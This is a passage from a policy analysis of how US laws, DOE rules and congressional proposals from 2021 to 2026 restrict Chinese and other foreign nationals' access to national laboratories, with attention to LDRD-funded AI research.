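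Levesque told Federal News Network that he had never supported bans on Chinese scientists and that the United States should compete harder to attract and retain talent. Robert Daly, a China expert at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, held a similar view. He said that the United States had benefited enormously from Chinese scientists but had to rethink its approach in some areas because of China's new weapons, according to EurAsian Times' *China Recruited Top US Scientists To Gain Military Edge*.

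The report covers hypersonics, penetrating warheads, drones, jet engines and quieter submarines. The closest parallel to AI is the lattice Boltzmann method for simulating fluids on a computer, which Chen and Shan Xiaowen worked on at Los Alamos in the early 1990s. Like most machine learning methods, it is openly published and has both civilian and military uses. Shan returned to China in 2011 to work on commercial aircraft and later ran a drone research center at SUSTech. An AI researcher could likewise learn general skills at Los Alamos and apply them to Chinese military problems years later.

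The route Strider describes, in which researchers return to China from Los Alamos, is more relevant to LDRD than the technologies involved. Postdocs make up 60 percent of Strider's returnees, and LDRD supports a large share of the postdocs at the NNSA laboratories. LDRD therefore probably paid for some of the returnees' work, although Strider does not identify any LDRD project. Strider's account of how much China benefited does not apply to general AI methods, because they are already public.

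### What the government did

The main presidential policy was already in place when Strider published its report. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) on January 14, 2021. It says funding agencies must require researchers to disclose their jobs and affiliations, all outside research support, any appointments, paid or unpaid, and any participation in or application to a foreign talent program. The rule would therefore have covered Lookman's application.

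The disclosure rule applies to LDRD research because it expressly includes researchers at contractor-operated government laboratories. NSPM-33's ban on joining talent programs is narrower. It binds only federal personnel and lets agencies decide whether to extend it to contractors, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a ban for recipients of federal research support. DOE's own orders already applied such a ban to contractors. NSPM-33 also directed the State Department to ensure that consular officers can consider visa applicants' research ties, funding and intended place of work. This can affect foreign postdocs before a laboratory assigns them to any project, whether or not LDRD funds it.

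The CHIPS and Science Act followed in August 2022. Broadly, the act defines a talent program as "malign" if a country of concern sponsors it and it pays people for conduct such as transferring intellectual property without permission or recruiting other researchers. The ban on members of such programs in section 10632 applies to federal awards, so it does not cover a laboratory scientist whose only funding is LDRD. DOE's own ban for laboratory staff is broader, which makes this gap matter less.

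DOE's public response to Strider was brief. The Washington Times reported that DOE said national security required "fierce protection of critical technology" and pointed to its vetting, counterintelligence reviews and restrictions on talent programs. In a statement to NBC News, reproduced by EurAsian Times, DOE added that it enforces export rules on releasing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. These measures cover all work at a laboratory, including LDRD projects. But they have little bearing on Strider's cases, most of which began before DOE tightened its rules.

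On October 5, 2022, Representative Michael Waltz and ten other House Republicans wrote to the energy secretary and the White House science adviser. Their letter described Strider's report as clear evidence that China had succeeded in "stealing" American research, a claim Strider had not made (Office of Rep. Waltz, 2022).

In their letter, the members asked whether DOE had known that Los Alamos researchers were in talent programs, and how effective its 2019 restrictions had been. Strider's data cannot show how effective the restrictions were, because public traces of the program were disappearing before they began, but DOE's quarterly reports from the laboratories might. The members did not mention LDRD or AI, and most of their other questions were about carrying out the CHIPS Act.

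In 2023 DOE created an Office of Research, Technology and Economic Security, which reviews grants, other financial assistance and loans. DOE describes a process in three phases:

1. Before DOE invites applications, the office checks the wording of the invitation and assesses how risky the technology is.
2. Before DOE selects a project for funding, the office looks into the applicants.
3. During the project, a change in personnel or ownership can set off another review.

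DOE set out its approach in a November 2024 memo and announced that the framework would apply to all its funding offices, including NNSA's (DOE 2024). When DOE finds a risk, it tries to reduce the risk through special conditions or reporting before it considers refusing funding.

The office reviews university teams that seek DOE grants for AI research, but evidently not laboratory teams that do the same research with LDRD money, since LDRD is neither a grant nor a loan.

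## Limits on who may enter the laboratories, December 2024 to August 2026

In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three NNSA laboratories. The ban is based on nationality, whereas DOE's earlier Order 486.1A was based on a researcher's foreign ties and DOE's Risk Matrix on the research topic. Members of Congress have since tried to extend the ban to all 17 laboratories.

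### The ban at the NNSA laboratories

The ban is part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 and took effect on April 15, 2025. Ambrose (2024) described its terms shortly before the vote in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*. The ban covers citizens and "agents" of the four countries. It exempts US citizens, permanent residents, and people involved in certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism work. The energy secretary can waive it case by case.

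The nonproliferation exemption is probably a response to an objection from the Biden administration. FYI reported that the administration had opposed an earlier House version because it would "severely limit" contact with Chinese and Russian experts on the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

DOE also has some freedom to decide which areas the ban covers. Congress's explanatory statement allows it to set restricted and open areas within facilities that do both weapons work and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility, the laser at Livermore. An LDRD team working on AI would benefit only if DOE included the team's offices and computers in an open area.

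The ban matters a good deal for LDRD because the three laboratories spend two-thirds of its money. By the rough estimate given earlier, perhaps 380 of the postdocs LDRD supports there hold temporary visas. The ban applies to those from the four countries, but nobody has published how many there are. Because the ban controls entry to buildings, a Chinese scientist elsewhere can still write a paper with colleagues at Los Alamos.

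Marco Rubio, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a ban at all 17 laboratories. Congress instead updated the process for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories.

### The February 2025 hearing

About eight weeks before the ban began, senators debated whether to go further. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) records the debate.

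Mike Lee, the Republican chairman, argued that China had systematically recruited scientists from American laboratories and was using their skills to build hypersonic missiles, penetrating warheads and submarines, much the same fields as in the Strider report. He argued for a rule based on nationality because Chinese law can compel citizens to hand information to the state. If that is right, vetting is not enough, because a researcher with a clean record may come under pressure later.

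Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed that the pressure is immense. She said that scientists doing open research publish their results but often leave out some of the data, the practical know-how and the failed attempts, and that China's collectors take these. Her point applies well to machine learning, where a team may try many models and training methods before it finds the one it publishes.

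Puglisi proposed a national center for open-source information and a pre-check for visiting researchers, with a faster process for those who accept clear standards. She did not ask for a general ban, and said that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only benefit China and that the government must protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity.

Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that foreign espionage was a growing danger but wanted DOE to brief the committee on how it was carrying out recent laws before Congress wrote new ones. He pointed out that international students earn 60 percent of American doctorates in computer science, and that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb, came from countries at war with the United States. He also thought the administration's recent layoffs of 1,800 DOE employees, some with high clearances, had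 created a security risk, because people in financial distress are easier to recruit as spies.

Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation under President Biden, testified that 60 percent of doctoral-level workers in computer science and mathematics were born abroad. She said the threat had grown during her 50 years in science, but she defended judging people individually, by their background, their projects and partners, and the access they would have. When a laboratory's leaders and DOE's counterintelligence staff disagreed about someone, the case came to her. She most feared that Congress would restrict staff even in research intended for publication.

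Heinrich's and Richmond's figures on how much American computer science depends on immigrants don't measure the harm this particular ban would do. Richmond's figure includes people who have since become citizens or permanent residents, and Senator Tom Cotton, who wants a wider ban, told the hearing that he did not mean them. Fermi and Bethe, as settled immigrants, could probably have worked at Los Alamos under the 2024 rule. The ban affects people with temporary visas, who make up more than half of the postdocs at federally funded research centers.

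The same exemption is awkward for Lee's side because it does not follow from their argument about Chinese law. A Chinese citizen who gets a green card still has the same legal duties to Beijing and may still have relatives there. Congress has in effect treated permanent residence as a sign of commitment to the United States, which is a reasonable compromise.

Nor does recruitment stop at Chinese nationals. Richmond said she had recently received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work.

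Paul Dabbar, the under secretary for science in President Trump's first term, asked the Senate to consider extending the NNSA ban to every laboratory. MeriTalk noted at the time that no such ban applied to the other laboratories. Dabbar also said that he had decided which foreign visitors to approve when he introduced the controls, but had heard that DOE had since delegated much of that authority to individual laboratories. He recommended that only the under secretaries who oversee the laboratories be able to approve hiring or visits from countries of risk, and that Congress receive a list of waivers. Cotton added that a person whom one laboratory rejects can apply to another. DOE could fix both the delegation of approvals and the repeat applications without a ban.

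A ban could also push some researchers toward China. The scientists who accepted offers from the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Program mostly lacked a faculty post abroad, and closing laboratory jobs to young Chinese researchers would leave more of them without a secure position. This is inferred from incentives rather than from data on departures, and many of those affected would presumably find work at American universities or companies.

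*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that risk-based vetting would let American AI labs protect national security while still recruiting the world's best researchers. Richmond's position is similar, and Lee's objection that vetting cannot predict pressure from Beijing applies to both.

### Containment Breach

In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China shifted the debate from who may enter the laboratories to what research is published with Chinese institutions. Its report, *Containment Breach*, combined publication data with grant records, Chinese-language sources and briefings from DOE. It counted about 4,350 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged DOE support and involved Chinese institutions. About half of these (2,200) involved what the committee calls China's defense research and industrial base. The papers drew on more than 730 DOE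 awards and contracts.

The committee defines the defense base broadly. It includes military bodies, state arms companies and the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, as well as every university that China's defense technology agency helps to administer. These universities can have many departments that do no military work. A joint paper with a weapons institute is much stronger evidence of risk than one with a civilian department at one of these universities, but both count equally toward the 2,200.

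The committee reports collaboration in sensitive fields including AI and machine learning, but two of its main case studies are about other subjects. In one, a professor at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory also held a position with a subsidiary of the nuclear weapons academy. In the other, an American professor who had long done DOE-funded work collaborated on nitrogen research that, according to Chinese sources, helped China develop powerful explosives. The committee also obtained a document, attributed to a Chinese government body, that credits a 12-year partnership with the same professor for advances in defense materials. These cases are more persuasive than the paper count because they include evidence of what China gained.

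Co-authorship alone is evidence only that people worked together and that both sides could read the result, not that the Chinese author entered a laboratory, learned anything unpublished or received American money. The American author may have done the work at a university, and a single paper from a large physics experiment can list hundreds of institutions. Publication also lags behind the work, as the committee acknowledges. Many of the awards began before June 2023 and peer review takes time, so some of the papers reflect collaborations that had already ended.

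Still, Puglisi's point about know-how applies here too, because people who write a paper together usually share a good deal that they leave out of it.

The finding most relevant to LDRD is the committee's complaint that DOE-supported papers often cite a laboratory's facility contract, which hides the scale and purpose of the support. If a Los Alamos scientist publishes a machine learning paper with a co-author in Harbin and cites contract 89233218CNA000001, LDRD, a weapons program or another agency may have paid for the work. The contract may also have paid only for the scientist's salary and some computer time. The paper counts toward the 4,350 in each case.

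Searching the acknowledgments of the 4,350 papers for the LDRD program's name and for Los Alamos project numbers would give a minimum for LDRD's share. Los Alamos gives each LDRD project a number, such as the 20140013DR on Lookman's slides, and some authors cite it. DOE could go further by matching authors with the laboratories' records of who charged time to LDRD.

The committee also found that DOE vets university research and laboratory staff through separate systems. This supports the conclusion that the DOE office that reviews grants does not examine ordinary LDRD teams. Richmond told the Senate that the office reviews laboratory agreements with foreign entities, so it might review an LDRD project with a formal foreign partner.

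In the committee's paraphrase, several DOE executives said they wanted Chinese researchers in the laboratories so that the researchers would see how advanced the United States is and tell their colleagues at home. The committee calls this "stunningly naïve". Its paraphrase is hostile, so it is weak evidence of what the executives meant. Richmond made a stronger argument in public, that American science needs the talent.

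### How many Chinese nationals work in the laboratories

*Containment Breach* reports nearly 2,000 Chinese researchers and contractors in 2025. Other counts are higher. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee's total for fiscal 2023, and LatestLY's *US Senators Urge Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* gives a total for fiscal 2024. Cotton and Lee published DOE data for fiscal 2025 in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, reproduced in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026).

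| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese and Russian citizens with access to laboratory premises, information or technology | Over 8,000 (of 40,000 foreigners) |
| 2024 | Chinese nationals approved to work at the laboratories, without permanent residents | 3,200 |
| 2025 | Chinese nationals in formal employment | 2,100 |
| 2025 | Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | 1,300 |
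| 2025 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | 1,900 |
| 2025 | Uses of shared facilities by Chinese nationals, in person or remotely | Over 5,000 |

Employment and long-term assignments are the categories closest to an LDRD post. Together they total about 3,400 in fiscal 2025, up slightly from 3,200 the year before, although the two years may not use the same definitions. These totals show no large fall in the year the NNSA ban began. That could mean that few Chinese nationals worked at those three laboratories before the ban, or that the annual total does not reflect departures after April. The letter does not break the numbers down by field, so it gives no count for AI.

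### The proposals of 2026

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defense bill for fiscal 2026 would bar nationals of the same four countries from all but the public parts of Energy Department facilities and add polygraph tests in counterintelligence investigations. These restrictions, which the newspaper called new, closely resemble the 2024 ban and are in a part of the bill on "Atomic Energy Defense", so they probably apply to weapons sites and not to laboratories like Berkeley or Argonne.

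The senators' later demands support that reading. In January 2026 eleven of them urged Wright to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, they warned that Chinese access was undermining American supremacy in AI while DOE was running the Genesis Mission, its large national AI program. In June, Cotton and Lee asked why DOE still let Chinese nationals work beside American scientists, whether any had access to export-controlled technology, and, most important for LDRD, whether DOE would cap their numbers in unclassified research.

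Their own answer is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which Cotton, Lee and four other Republicans introduced in March 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 929* (2025). Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13, 2026. The draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), goes beyond the NNSA ban in several ways:

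- It covers all 17 laboratories and adds Cuba to the four countries.
- It prohibits access to a laboratory's information and technology as well as its premises, which would apparently end remote work and remote use of its computers.
- It would end access that a laboratory has already approved, starting on the day the bill becomes law.
- For a waiver, the energy secretary must consult DOE's intelligence office and a senior FBI official, certify that the benefits outweigh the risks, and notify Congress within 30 days.

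Permanent residents would remain exempt. The bill has no exception for fundamental research, so a Chinese postdoc on an openly published LDRD project would still need a waiver.

The legislation may not get the broad support from both parties that the Washington Free Beacon expected. Cotton's office complained in June that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the Senate bill, and AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the House bill.

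Other members of Congress have tried to put conditions on intelligence funding. On July 13, the Office of Congresswoman Claudia Tenney (2026) announced the No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act, which would stop intelligence agencies from funding work at laboratories that admit people from hostile nations without suitable protections. A week later, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a stricter condition in its annual bill, under which a laboratory would get no money from the National Intelligence Program unless it denied entry to everyone from countries of concern, such as China, Russia and Iran.

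Unlike a ban, this would let each laboratory choose. A laboratory with little intelligence work might give up the intelligence funding and keep its Chinese staff, but one with a lot would probably bar them, even from projects unrelated to intelligence. Giving up the funding would also reduce a laboratory's LDRD funds, since LDRD takes a percentage of the money for other agencies' work too.

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Defense bills included the access limits of both 2024 and 2025, so this one is an obvious place for another attempt to limit access.

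DOE rewrote its own laboratory directives that August for a different purpose, which Wright described in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) as removing "unnecessary barriers" for scientists while keeping rigorous security standards. The announcement does not mention foreign nationals. The new LDRD order, 413.2D, reduced federal checks on individual projects and added no rule on nationality.

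### One applicant at Berkeley and Los Alamos

A hypothetical case illustrates the combined effect of these rules. A Chinese citizen with a new doctorate and no green card applies for an LDRD-funded post in machine learning. She wants to train models that predict how materials behave, and the laboratory plans to publish the results.

| | Berkeley | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | She can take the post after the usual screening, even if she keeps a job in China | The same, for unclassified work |
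| Late 2020 | She must be in no Chinese talent program, and must give up most other professional ties to China or get an exemption | The same |
| 2026, under the NNSA ban | Much the same as in 2020, with the Risk Matrix now covering AI | She cannot enter non-public areas without a waiver from the energy secretary |

The first row relies on Dabbar's testimony that, when he took over, DOE policy allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time. Her topic might also have mattered in late 2020, though it is unclear whether the Risk Matrix already included AI, as it clearly does by 2026. Work on general algorithms would normally bring no extra controls, but if she trained a generative model on data about a restricted battery material, DOE headquarters might have to approve her.

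All the rules in the table would apply to her equally if a regular DOE program, rather than LDRD, paid her salary. A green card would lift the ban at Los Alamos, even though her skills and her family in China would be the same. If Congress passes the GATE Act, Berkeley will also have to refuse her unless she gets a waiver. Until then, she can apply to the 14 laboratories outside the NNSA ban.
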